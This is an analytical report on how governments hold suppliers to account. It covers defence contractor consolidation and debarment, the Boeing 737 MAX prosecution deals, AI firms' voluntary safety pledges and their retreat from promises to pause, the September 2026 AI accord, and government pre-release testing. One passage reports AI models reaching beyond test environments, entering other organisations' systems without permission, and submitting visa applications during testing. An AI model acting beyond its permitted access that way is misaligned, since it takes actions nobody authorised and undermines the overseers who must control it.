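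Consolidation makes it harder for the Pentagon to punish a supplier. If the Pentagon excluded one of 13 equal missile makers, each of the others would have to produce about 8% more to fill the gap. If it excluded one of three, the other two would each have to produce 50% more, which could take years of building factories and training staff. The Pentagon found no significant correlation between consolidation and higher prices, according to JD Supra's *Report on the State of Competition within the Defense Industrial Base*, and Selinger (2022) quotes the Pentagon's view that some mergers made companies more efficient.

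David Sacks thought the country could do without any one frontier AI developer because it had five. The same is not true of the five defence contractors, because they make different things. Only Lockheed Martin builds the F-35 fighter, so the Pentagon cannot get more of them from Northrop Grumman. AI models are easier to swap, at least until a customer has built its systems around one of them.

### The Defense Industry Initiative

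In the early 1980s, the press reported that contractors had charged the Pentagon hundreds of dollars for a hammer or a toilet seat, and prosecutors accused some large firms of billing for work they had not done. President Reagan appointed a commission under David Packard, a founder of Hewlett-Packard. Its interim report in February 1986 suggested that self-governance might curb misconduct that federal rules could not. Representatives of 18 contractors then drafted six principles, according to ITCILO's *Defense Industry Initiative on Business Ethics And Conduct*. By the time the commission finished its work that June, 33 companies had signed them, according to *In Defense of Ethics*.

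The signatories promised to adopt written codes of ethics, train their employees in them, and let staff report wrongdoing without fear of retaliation. They also promised to disclose their own violations to the government, share good practices with one another, and account publicly for what they had done. The Packard Commission's *Conduct and Accountability* (1986) printed the text as an appendix.

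Many American companies outside the defence industry later adopted similar programmes. It is easy to check whether a company has a code of ethics, but much harder to tell whether the initiative reduced fraud. NDIA, a defence industry association, says that courts convicted a number of companies and individuals of misconduct in dozens of defence programmes between 1986 and 1990, most notably after an investigation called Operation Ill Wind. Some of that misconduct predated the initiative, so the convictions don't prove that it failed. *Regulation vs. self-governed compliance in government procurement* (2000) studied the initiative's "perceived impact", but perceptions are weaker evidence than a fall in fraud would be.

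The record is clearer on the promise to self-report, which firms kept less well than the promise to write a code. This is unsurprising, because a firm that reports its own fraud invites an investigation it might otherwise have escaped. In 2007 the Justice Department asked for a binding rule because few contractors were voluntarily disclosing suspected fraud. Since December 2008, contractors have had to disclose credible evidence of certain crimes connected with their contracts, and the government can exclude a company whose managers knowingly fail to do so.

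### Who gets excluded from contracts

The government can exclude a company by suspending it, usually until an investigation or court case ends, or by debarring it, normally for up to three years. Officials generally may not invite bids from an excluded company, award it contracts or approve it as a subcontractor, according to the Congressional Research Service (2015). Its existing contracts usually continue, and the head of an agency can waive the restrictions for a compelling reason.

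Critics say the largest suppliers are "too big to debar". *FCPA Sanctions*, a law article on companies that bribe foreign officials, argues that the government depends too much on a few large firms to exclude them from contracts. Amey, of the Project On Government Oversight, a group that campaigns against waste and corruption, reported in *Suspension and debarment* that none of the 43,000 people and businesses then excluded was a large contractor. The law firm Jenner & Block found that small American firms were again excluded far more often than large ones in fiscal 2025.

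A fair comparison needs exclusion rates by firm size rather than these counts, because there are far more small firms than large ones. If there were 100 large contractors and officials excluded 1% of all firms regardless of size, they would exclude one large contractor on average, and there would be a 37% chance of finding none on the list. Exclusion rates by size are hard to calculate because the government's data do not record size. GAO's *Small Business Suspension and Debarment by the Department of Defense* (1987) reported the same problem. The Pentagon had suspended 112 firms in fiscal years 1983 to 1985, and GAO could identify 40 as small businesses, but neither the Pentagon nor the Small Business Administration kept track of size. Mondaq describes analysts still matching firms to sizes themselves for fiscal 2016.

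Mass suspensions distort the totals further. *Understanding Procurement-Based Suspension and Debarment in Federal Contracting* (McAdams, Elling and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Small Business Administration suspended nearly 7,000 Minnesota borrowers at the end of 2025 and more than 1,000 firms in a small-business contracting programme soon afterwards. Hardly any of them could have been large firms.

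Large firms may also deserve exclusion less often by the government's own standard. Exclusion is meant to protect the government from untrustworthy suppliers, and Grandon's *Suspension and debarment of contractors* points out that the regulations rule out using it as punishment. A large company can dismiss the culprits, hire a compliance department and show that it is now responsible. This is harder for a company of five people, where the culprit is often the owner. JD Supra says contractors often wrongly believe that a firm can be too big or too important to exclude, and notes that officials give credit for prompt self-reporting.

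Boeing's history suggests that the government's willingness to punish a supplier depends at least as much on whether a rival is available as on the supplier's size. In July 2003 the Air Force suspended three of Boeing's space-launch units because Boeing had obtained confidential documents from Lockheed Martin, and it moved about $1 billion of launches to Lockheed, which had a comparable rocket. The suspension lasted 20 months. Boeing paid $615 million in 2006 to settle charges over this and another matter, and the Air Force cited a "compelling national interest" in letting it keep competing for contracts, according to Fortune (2024). In December 2006 the two companies combined their launch businesses with the government's approval, so the Air Force could no longer punish one by giving its launches to the other. The Pentagon has also been willing to lose a supplier when officials thought others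 could do the work, as when it excluded Anthropic in 2026.

### Company staff who certify aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve the design of every American airliner, but it lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking. Under a system the FAA adopted in 2005, a manufacturer selects and pays the employees who approve parts of a design on the FAA's behalf. In the late 2010s, about 1,500 Boeing employees did this work, overseen by an FAA office of fewer than 50 people.

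Delegation makes sense because the FAA could not afford to employ specialists in every part of an aircraft, and most of them already work for manufacturers. American airlines had no major fatal crash between 2009 and 2025, while the FAA relied heavily on delegation. But the employees who do this delegated work depend on the manufacturer for their pay and careers. In a 2016 Boeing survey that a House committee later obtained, 39% of those who replied said they had perceived undue pressure.

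The 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017, had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilot. Boeing designed it for unusual high-speed manoeuvres but later extended it to low speeds, so it could also act soon after take-off. It relied on one sensor at a time.

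The FAA's Aircraft Evaluation Group decided how much training pilots needed to move from older 737s to the MAX. Two of Boeing's technical pilots misled this group about the MCAS software. According to the charge the Department of Justice filed, a Boeing employee emailed the FAA in January 2017 asking it to delete MCAS from its training report, on the grounds that the software worked only far outside normal flight. The FAA left MCAS out, and airlines did not teach their pilots about it.

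Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 157. On both flights, faulty sensor readings had triggered MCAS, an automated flight-control system on the Boeing 737 MAX. China's regulator grounded the MAX the day after the second crash. The FAA, which had the closest relationship with Boeing, grounded it two days later.

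Delegation explains only part of this failure, because the people Boeing's pilots deceived were the FAA's own employees. Other Boeing staff had told different FAA officials about the extension to low speeds, but the officials deciding on pilot training did not know about it. Congress tightened the rules in December 2020, partly by giving the FAA more control over which company employees could act for it.

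### Three agreements with prosecutors

The Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States on 7 January 2021 and agreed the same day to defer the prosecution for three years. The department would drop the charge if Boeing kept its promises, which included an effective programme to prevent fraud. The department's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2021) set the total cost to Boeing at $2,513.6 million: $1,770 million for airlines, $500 million for the victims' families and a criminal penalty of $243.6 million.

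The criminal penalty was $243.6 million, exactly what Boeing had expected to save by avoiding simulator training for pilots. A fine equal to the gain cannot deter a company that expects to escape detection some of the time. At a 50% chance of detection, the expected fine would be only $121.8 million. Boeing's other losses were far larger, including the worldwide grounding, which cost it roughly $20 billion and which prosecutors could not have waived.

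The 2021 agreement did not require an independent monitor. The department reasoned that the misconduct was not widespread, that senior managers had not facilitated it, and that Boeing would report on its own progress. On 5 January 2024, two days before the agreement's term ended, a panel blew off a 737 MAX flown by Alaska Airlines. On 14 May the department told the court that Boeing had breached the agreement.

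Boeing had failed to extend its anti-fraud programme to its factories. Its own safety assessments between 2021 and 2023 had warned that work done out of sequence could lead it to deliver unsafe aircraft. Executives had prioritised moving aircraft through the factory over fixing the problem, according to the findings attached to the Department of Justice's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025). The department's documents do not say that the blown-out panel led the department to declare a breach. Victims' families think it did, and the timing supports them, since the department had overseen Boeing for three years before the blowout without declaring one.

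In July 2024 Boeing agreed to plead guilty and serve three years of probation under an independent monitor, according to the Department of Justice's *Government Status Report and Proposed Plea Agreement* (2024). Judge Reed O'Connor of the US District Court for the Northern District of Texas rejected the deal on 5 December in an *Order* (2024). He objected to the court's small role in supervising Boeing and to a clause on diversity in choosing the monitor, which he thought would bring race into the decision. He also wrote that the government's own attempt to make Boeing comply had failed.

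The government then gave up its demand for a guilty plea. On 29 May 2025, under a new administration, it signed an agreement not to prosecute and asked O'Connor to dismiss the charge. The main terms of the three deals were as follows:

| | 2021 agreement | 2024 plea (rejected) | 2025 agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conviction | No | Yes | No |
| New criminal penalty | $243.6 million | $243.6 million | $243.6 million |
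| New money for families | $500 million | For the court to decide | $444.5 million |
| Required spending on compliance and safety | None specified | $455 million | $455 million |
| Outside overseer | None | Monitor chosen by the department | Consultant chosen by Boeing |
| Length | Three years | Three years | Two years |

The department valued the 2025 deal at over $1.1 billion. This included $455 million, the same sum as in the rejected plea, and Boeing could count spending since July 2024 towards that amount. The families gained a guaranteed payment without further litigation. Some relatives wanted a trial. Relatives of more than 110 of the 346 victims supported the deal, wanted a settlement before trial or did not object, according to the Department of Justice's *Government Status Report and Consent Motion* (2025).

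O'Connor granted the dismissal on 6 November 2025 despite his objections to it. In his *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), he called the government's fear of losing at trial "unserious", since Boeing had already signed a confession. The government had cited a jury's acquittal of one of the technical pilots, but the pilot had argued that he was a scapegoat for the company. O'Connor also agreed with the families that the deal did too little to protect the flying public. He approved the dismissal because precedent allowed him to refuse only if prosecutors had acted in bad faith, given no real reasons or neglected the victims' rights.

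The families appealed, and on 31 March 2026 the Fifth Circuit held in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) that it had no jurisdiction to review the merits of the dismissal. It refused a rehearing on 22 May, according to the Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*. Sack (2025), in *Boeing DPA Drama Comes To a Close*, concludes that prosecutors have wide discretion and that judges can do very little to review it. If Boeing breaks the new agreement, the department can revive the charge, but it alone decides whether there has been a breach and whether to prosecute.

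### Did the Pentagon's needs protect Boeing?

Boeing's defence work certainly affected how the government handled the consequences of a conviction. Shepardson reported that US government contracts supplied 37% of Boeing's revenue in 2023. After the company agreed to plead guilty, it discussed with the Pentagon how to keep those contracts, according to Fortune's *Boeing’s guilty plea to criminal charge* (2024). A defence official told Airport Technology that prosecutors had advised the Pentagon and the Air Force about the case. The plea agreement committed prosecutors to tell debarment officials about Boeing's cooperation and reforms if the company asked.

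There is no proof that Boeing's defence work influenced prosecutors' decision not to seek a conviction. Experts told Fortune (2025) that dismissal spared Boeing a conviction that could have endangered its contracts, but that benefit was not necessarily the prosecutors' motive. The reasons prosecutors listed in the 2021 and 2025 agreements do not mention defence. This omission is also weak evidence that defence played no part, because the Justice Department's general policy is for prosecutors to consider the wider consequences of convicting a company.

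Boeing's defence work may explain the leniency it received in 2025, but its civil business could explain it equally well. In March 2025, between the rejected plea and the new deal, President Trump announced that Boeing would build the Air Force's next fighter, the F-47. But Boeing is also one of the country's largest exporters, and the president was promoting its airliners abroad. The 2024 plea is also evidence that the Pentagon's needs did not make a conviction impossible, since prosecutors sought one when the military depended on Boeing just as much. They probably expected the Pentagon to let Boeing keep its contracts.

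Dependence on Boeing explains the removal of the monitor least well, because a monitor would not have deprived the Pentagon of any aircraft. The Justice Department said that Boeing had improved and that the FAA was already watching it closely. It also cited a policy on monitors issued on 12 May 2025, the same day its talks with Boeing produced the outline of a deal. A general preference for lighter supervision of companies would explain the change even if the Pentagon's needs played no part.

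### What a long relationship can achieve

Defenders of close relationships argue that a government that expects to deal with a company for decades can demand reforms that a one-off buyer could not, and that it would lose this influence if it stopped buying. After the crashes, while the government was investigating it, Boeing created a permanent safety committee on its board and made its engineers report to the chief engineer instead of to the heads of business units. Prosecutors cited both changes among their reasons for the 2021 agreement. The German company Siemens pleaded guilty in a corruption case in 2008 but remained eligible for US contracts because the Pentagon's purchasing agency judged it a responsible supplier. It then overhauled its compliance under an outside monitor.

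The FAA's treatment of Boeing is the best evidence for this argument. After the panel blew off in January 2024, the agency limited 737 MAX production to 38 aircraft a month and put full-time inspectors in Boeing's main factories, where they could talk freely to staff. It raised the limit to 42 in October 2025, once it was satisfied with Boeing's progress. Few private customers could have imposed anything similar, because an airline that left Boeing would have had to wait years for aircraft from Airbus.

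But Boeing still breached the 2021 agreement despite the changes it made after the crashes, and the FAA imposed its limit only after another accident. The government's long relationship with Boeing gave it the chance to demand changes but did not ensure that it would. The FAA's limit was also easier for the government to carry out than exclusion from defence contracts. It reduced Boeing's income for as long as the problems lasted, while the Air Force could still buy tankers and fighters. Airlines waiting for aircraft bore much of the burden, which may be why the FAA had not imposed such a limit before the accident.

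## AI firms' pledges to the White House, 2023 to 2026

AI firms began making safety pledges to President Biden's White House in July 2023. No law backed these pledges, whereas the FAA could cap Boeing's production because American law gives it authority over every airliner. President Trump, who took office in January 2025, wanted faster AI development and fewer rules. What happened to the pledges after that helps show whether firms keep a promise once the government has stopped asking about it.

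### Eight promises in Washington and one in Seoul

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first pledges. Eight more firms, including Nvidia and Palantir, joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Each firm promised to:

1. test its models for dangers, using both its own staff and outsiders
2. share information about dangers with governments and other firms
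3. protect the weights of unreleased models from theft
4. reward outsiders who report flaws
5. help people recognise AI-generated sound and images
6. report publicly on what its models can do, where they fail and how people should use them
7. research risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy
8. build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer

The firms said they would keep these promises until regulations covered the same issues. Congress has passed no such law, so the promises formally still apply. The July version covered only models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 and every other model then on the market, so a firm could release a slightly weaker model without testing it. The September version covered any model more powerful than the firm's own best.

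In May 2024, at a Seoul summit hosted by the South Korean and British governments, 16 firms made a promise that could restrict them much more than the White House pledges. Several had already signed those pledges, but xAI, France's Mistral, Samsung and China's Zhipu had not. Each firm promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, stating how it would measure severe risks and how much risk it would consider intolerable. If it could not keep a model's risk below that level, it would not develop or release the model. The firms could take advice on the levels from their home governments, but each firm set its own and could later change it.

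In October 2023, Biden went beyond voluntary pledges with an executive order that required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The firms no longer had to report their tests, but their pledges remained in place, though Biden's officials had never set up a way to monitor them.

The Seoul deadline came three weeks later, and many firms met it even though the White House had lost interest. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their frameworks that February, and METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, counted 12 firms with one by March. xAI published a draft, promised a final version within three months and missed that date. A framework takes little effort to write, though, and anyone can see whether a firm has published one.

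### Scoring firms on what they disclose

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* covers all eight of the 2023 promises. The researchers split them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a firm has a programme to detect threats from its own staff. They searched what the 16 firms had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored each firm, agreed on 76% of the 480 scores and settled the rest with their colleagues.

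The firms' average score was about 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple, the last to sign, scored lowest with 13%. No firm got a point for helping citizens understand what AI can and can't do, although all of them had promised to.

The average of 17% for protecting model weights comes from 11 firms that scored no points and five that scored one or two out of three. The paper's results section gives 22.9% instead, which can't be right, because five firms with at most two points each could not raise the average above 21%. Firms have an innocent reason to say little about security, since describing their defences could help a thief. But for each of the three indicators, at least one firm published something.

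High scores can also mislead. The firms averaged 92% on helping people recognise AI-generated sound and images, partly because half of them made no models that generate either and got the points automatically. Meta got a point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms makes child abuse harder to detect.

Firms closer to the government scored higher. OpenAI and Anthropic, the top two, were the only ones with agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute, now called CAISI, test their models. This fits the lock-in hypothesis, but one of the 30 points was for sharing information with the government, and both firms earned it through those agreements. Without that indicator, OpenAI would still lead, but Anthropic would tie with Google, which had no such agreement. Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, against 41%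 for the other firms. The members include the largest developers, which have the most staff to write reports, so size could explain both their scores and their closeness to officials.

Because the study measures disclosure, a firm that describes a weak programme well may get full marks. The scores also can't show whether the pledge changed what a firm did. For example, every firm described what its models could do, but firms had a reason to do that without the pledge, since it advertises their products.

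The researchers counted only what firms had published by 31 December 2024, while Biden was still in office, so Trump's lack of interest can't explain the low scores. Even under the administration that asked for the pledges, most firms had not shown that they were keeping them.

### The promise to stop

A promise to stop at a dangerous level is harder to keep than a promise to publish a report, because a firm that stops could lose its place among the leaders. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a research and campaign group, published an index of AI firms' safety practices. Its reviewers said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development near stated danger levels, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*.

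Seven outside reviewers graded nine firms on 37 indicators. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Those three and Alibaba did not answer the institute's survey, so the reviewers relied on public material for them. Mistral objected that the index penalised developers who publish their models' weights, which lets customers add their own safety controls.

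The institute is not neutral. In 2023 it organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and several of the reviewers share its fears about advanced AI, so its grades partly reflect a strict standard. The finding about promises to pause depends less on the reviewers' opinions, because anyone can compare a firm's old policy with its new one.

In February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that its use of its own safety measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. In April, OpenAI changed its framework to say that it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first announce the change and satisfy itself that this would not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm.

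Anthropic's retreat was more striking because its promise had been so clear. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, the company said it would pause training if its models' abilities exceeded what its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 it replaced that pledge with promises to publish regular risk reports and safety goals. It would still delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that stopping while competitors went ahead would not help anyone.

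Anthropic also said it made the change because tests could not clearly show whether a model had crossed a danger level, some of the planned security measures were too hard for one firm to achieve alone, and the federal government had shown little interest in safety rules. It announced the change in the same week that its dispute with the Pentagon over military use reached a crisis, but none of these reasons concerned that dispute.

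OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all published their new policies, so outsiders could see the change and criticise it. But an AI firm could release itself from a pledge by publishing a new document, whereas Schelling's house buyer had to persuade the other party to the bet to release him.

### Pressure from rivals and a government that looked away

The effects of competition and of the government's loss of interest can't be separated by date, because the Chinese firm DeepSeek released R1 on the day Trump revoked Biden's order. R1 was a cheap model that came close to OpenAI's best reasoning model at the time. The firms mostly blamed their rivals, which is plausible but also makes them look better than saying they wanted the revenue.

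The two causes also work together. Suppose two firms would each earn 60 if both paused and 50 if both raced, because racing makes a costly accident more likely. If only one raced, it would earn 80 and the other 20. Each firm earns more by racing whatever the other does, although both would earn more if both paused than if both raced.

A government could solve this problem by fining any firm that raced. The fine would have to exceed 30, because a firm earns 50 by racing and 20 by pausing. If officials waived half the fines, each fine would have to exceed 60. Without a fine, a firm that expects its rival to race has no commercial reason to keep its promise.

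Biden's White House had not fined anyone for breaking a pledge either. In January 2025, the firms mainly lost the prospect that binding rules would soon apply to everybody. That prospect had made it less risky for a firm to promise restraint on its own, because it could hope that the law would eventually restrain its rivals too. Competition probably did more than the change of president to weaken the promises to pause, but the new administration made it much harder for any firm to believe that binding rules were coming.

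### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

The government's interest revived in 2026 after a series of accidents. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed that their models had reached beyond test environments, and Anthropic's models had entered other organisations' systems without permission. On 29 September, Trump, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that Trump published it as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", using his preferred name for AI.

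The document has four points. On 3 December the companies agreed on dates for them, which Stan lists:

| Point | What each firm promised | Date agreed in December |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Internal controls | Monitor models' abilities and alignment in training and use, and make sure they don't hack other systems | Announce a timetable by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
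| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the firm fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December |
| Outside auditor | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by 31 December |
| Board committee | Receive reports from the control teams and auditors, and make sure that the firm fixes problems | Aim to meet by 31 January |

Under the 2023 pledges, outsiders tested models and reported flaws. The accord adds an outside audit of each firm's safety controls, and its dates make it easier to see whether a firm has acted. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) called the accord a positive step in many ways. Londono works for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that generally prefers self-regulation to new federal rules.

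Each firm chooses its own auditor. Under the pledge, firms are to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator" (Free Press Journal, *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*). Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the pledge does not define who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could hire the consultants who designed its controls, or limit the audit to controls it already knows are sound. The objection is right, although Desai runs a company that sells AI audits and might gain from stricter rules on who may do them.

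These auditors are not an independent check, because their findings go to a committee of the firm's own board and none of the four points requires the firm to publish them. A firm that dislikes the findings could presumably hire a different auditor the next year.

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were already discussing a stricter arrangement, in which an industry body would test advanced models before release (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). Hassabis's proposal for an AI version of FINRA had prompted the talks. If such a body assigned the auditors, a developer could not choose a lenient one. Even a strict auditor would face a technical problem, though. Krywko warns in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

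### What happens if a firm breaks the accord

The accord sets no penalty for breaking it, so officials have none to waive. Duball reported that Trump praised the firms' "tremendous self-policing" and named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI. He did not mention the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against companies that deceive consumers. The FTC might be able to bring a case against a firm that publicly promised an audit and never held one, but it would have to show that the promise misled customers about something that mattered to them.

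Days later Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs include the FTC's chairman; Emil Michael, who joined the administration as the Pentagon's head of technology; and Scott Kupor, a former partner at Andreessen Horowitz, the investment firm that helped fund the campaign against strict state AI rules. Two of the officials who would judge a breach therefore came from organisations that buy from AI firms or invest in them. They may understand the industry better as a result, but they also know what damage a harsh penalty would do.

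*Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force first acted after an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing. The task force told AI firms to report such incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). These reports would help officials learn of dangers that a firm might otherwise not disclose.

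Officials can also hurt a firm without using the accord. The Commerce Department's export controls had already forced Anthropic to disable its Fable 5 model. But the government can impose such controls whether or not a firm has kept its promises, so they deter breaches of the accord only if firms believe that officials will use them to punish breaches.

The accord also shows the limits of what the government wanted. The administration had become worried about models that hack other systems, which the first point addresses, but none of the four points requires a firm to stop developing a dangerous model. The government's interest in safety had returned without bringing back the firms' promises to pause, so its earlier loss of interest was probably not the only reason the firms had dropped them. Trump wanted to win the AI race and opposed federal legislation, so he had little reason to ask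 for a promise that might slow American firms.

### Firms that ask for limits on everyone

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September, with support from Altman, Hassabis and Musk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, he described a law that would bind all the leading developers. The law would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the firms, and let the government block risky training. A firm that built a much stronger model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei still opposes a general pause.

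This addresses the problem Anthropic cited as a reason for abandoning its promise. In the earlier example, both firms would vote to fine whoever raced, even though neither would pause alone.

Amodei also announced some restraint that did not depend on a law. Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research to make AI more capable. These steps have a financial cost, since a delayed model earns nothing. But smaller-scale research continued, and forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous abilities by a median of only two to three days. Anthropic can also end the waits at any time, as it ended its promise to pause.

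Altman and Brockman of OpenAI made a different proposal the same day, according to The Next Web. They wanted the developers to agree among themselves on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A firm would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

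OpenAI suggested basing the limit on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The higher the probability a model gives to the correct next word, the lower its perplexity. Perplexity is easy to compute, so firms could compare results without revealing much about how they built their models. Four days later Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI on the idea, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A perplexity limit would also push firms towards reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through trial and error at tasks, because this can make a model much more capable without making it better at predicting text.

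An agreement between the firms would also have no enforcer. Each firm would still be tempted to race, and a rival that never signed could ignore the limits. Competitors that agree to hold back their products may break antitrust law, which gives them a reason to want the government involved.

David Sacks, who advises Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. He had made the same charge against Anthropic in October 2025. Amodei replied then that the company had supported exempting smaller firms, those with annual revenue below $500 million, from the main duties of California's AI safety law.

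That reply answers part of the objection. Stigler's theory predicts that established firms will favour rules that hurt their competitors more than themselves, and some of Amodei's rules could do that. A $20 million risk assessment takes 0.1% of the revenue of a firm that earns $20 billion a year, but 20% of the revenue of a start-up that earns $100 million. An exemption for small firms would remove this burden until they grew. But if the exemption depended only on training costs, not revenue, it would not help a well-funded newcomer that trained a frontier model before it had many customers.

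The 60-to-90-day wait that Anthropic proposed is much harder to explain as capture. It would apply to a firm that had just built a much stronger model, so it would mainly slow the leaders, including Anthropic, and give others time to catch up.

Sacks's charge applies more strongly to the plan to let the government block training. An official who could stop a dangerous training run could also approve one for a firm whose models the Pentagon wanted, and refuse permission to a rival that had fallen out of favour. Amodei's proposal for evaluators inside the firms would make such favouritism easier to detect, provided they could report their findings to someone other than that official.

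## Government testing of AI models before release

In 2023, AI firms promised to let outsiders test their models, and the US government soon became one of the testers. At first, a firm could refuse testing without much risk. By the summer of 2026, a leading American developer could hardly refuse, because officials had shown that they could take a model off the market within hours. Meanwhile, the government told the public less about how it judged models and what it found.

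### What the testing agreements allow

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements with the US AI Safety Institute in August 2024, according to MeriTalk. The agreements gave the institute access to each firm's major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that they did not provide for public transparency about the tests. The institute still published some results in late 2024, in joint reports with its British counterpart on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

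The Trump administration renamed the institute CAISI in June 2025 and later renegotiated both agreements to reflect its own priorities. On 5 May 2026 CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), announced similar agreements with three more firms, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (*CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). Developers often give CAISI versions of a model with weaker safeguards or none, so that testers can measure what the underlying model can do. Experts from other agencies can take part, and some tests can be held in classified settings.

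By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. NIST didn't name the models, give any results or mention any power to stop a release. It wrote that the agreements support "driving voluntary product improvements", so the firms apparently decide what to do about a bad finding.

CAISI publishes assessments of Chinese models, such as DeepSeek's and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Anyone can download these models, so CAISI doesn't need the developers' cooperation and loses nothing by criticising them. It may also have a motive to criticise them, since its duties, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, include opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". The page uses CAISI's new name, which probably follows from Trump's order that agencies say "super intelligence"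 instead of AI. CAISI has to both promote an industry and look for its dangers, as the Atomic Energy Commission did.

CAISI's director has little protection from the White House. Chris Fall became director in 2026 after the administration reportedly pushed out Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee who had held the job for four days, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

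### An order that created no licence

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's Mythos models were so good at finding software flaws that officials began to consider stricter controls. Trump planned to sign an executive order on 21 May but cancelled the ceremony because he worried that the order would weaken America's lead in AI. The draft gave the government 90 days to review a model before release. The Next Web calls this review mandatory, while Tom's Hardware reports only that the final order cut the period to 30 days.

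Trump signed that version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. Its text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework with three steps:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model in development counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
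3. The developer and the government together choose which partners get the model early.

Press reports often describe the 30 days as coming before public release, but a firm may share a model with partners long before the public gets it. If partners had a model to themselves for a month, for example, the government could see it two months before the public did.

The director of the NSA decides which models the order covers, using a secret benchmark of their ability to hack. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) stressed that this gives the decision to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as NIST. The NSA also uses these models. Three days after signing the order, Trump told national security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff, so the agency that judges a model may also be impatient to have it. Because the benchmark covers only hacking,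 a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify unless it was also good at hacking.

The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, but this does not guarantee that firms can release a model without permission. The disclaimer limits only what that section of the order authorises, and another clause preserves every power agencies already have by law. A third clause prevents companies from suing to enforce the order. The Commerce Department used its existing power over exports against Anthropic ten days later.

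### Anthropic withdraws two models

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June. Fable had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos had fewer and went only to vetted organisations that used it to defend computer systems. Before the release, testers from the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic had spent thousands of hours trying to get past Fable's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

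On 12 June, Anthropic received a government directive to cut off access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. It said the government's letter gave no details of the security concern.

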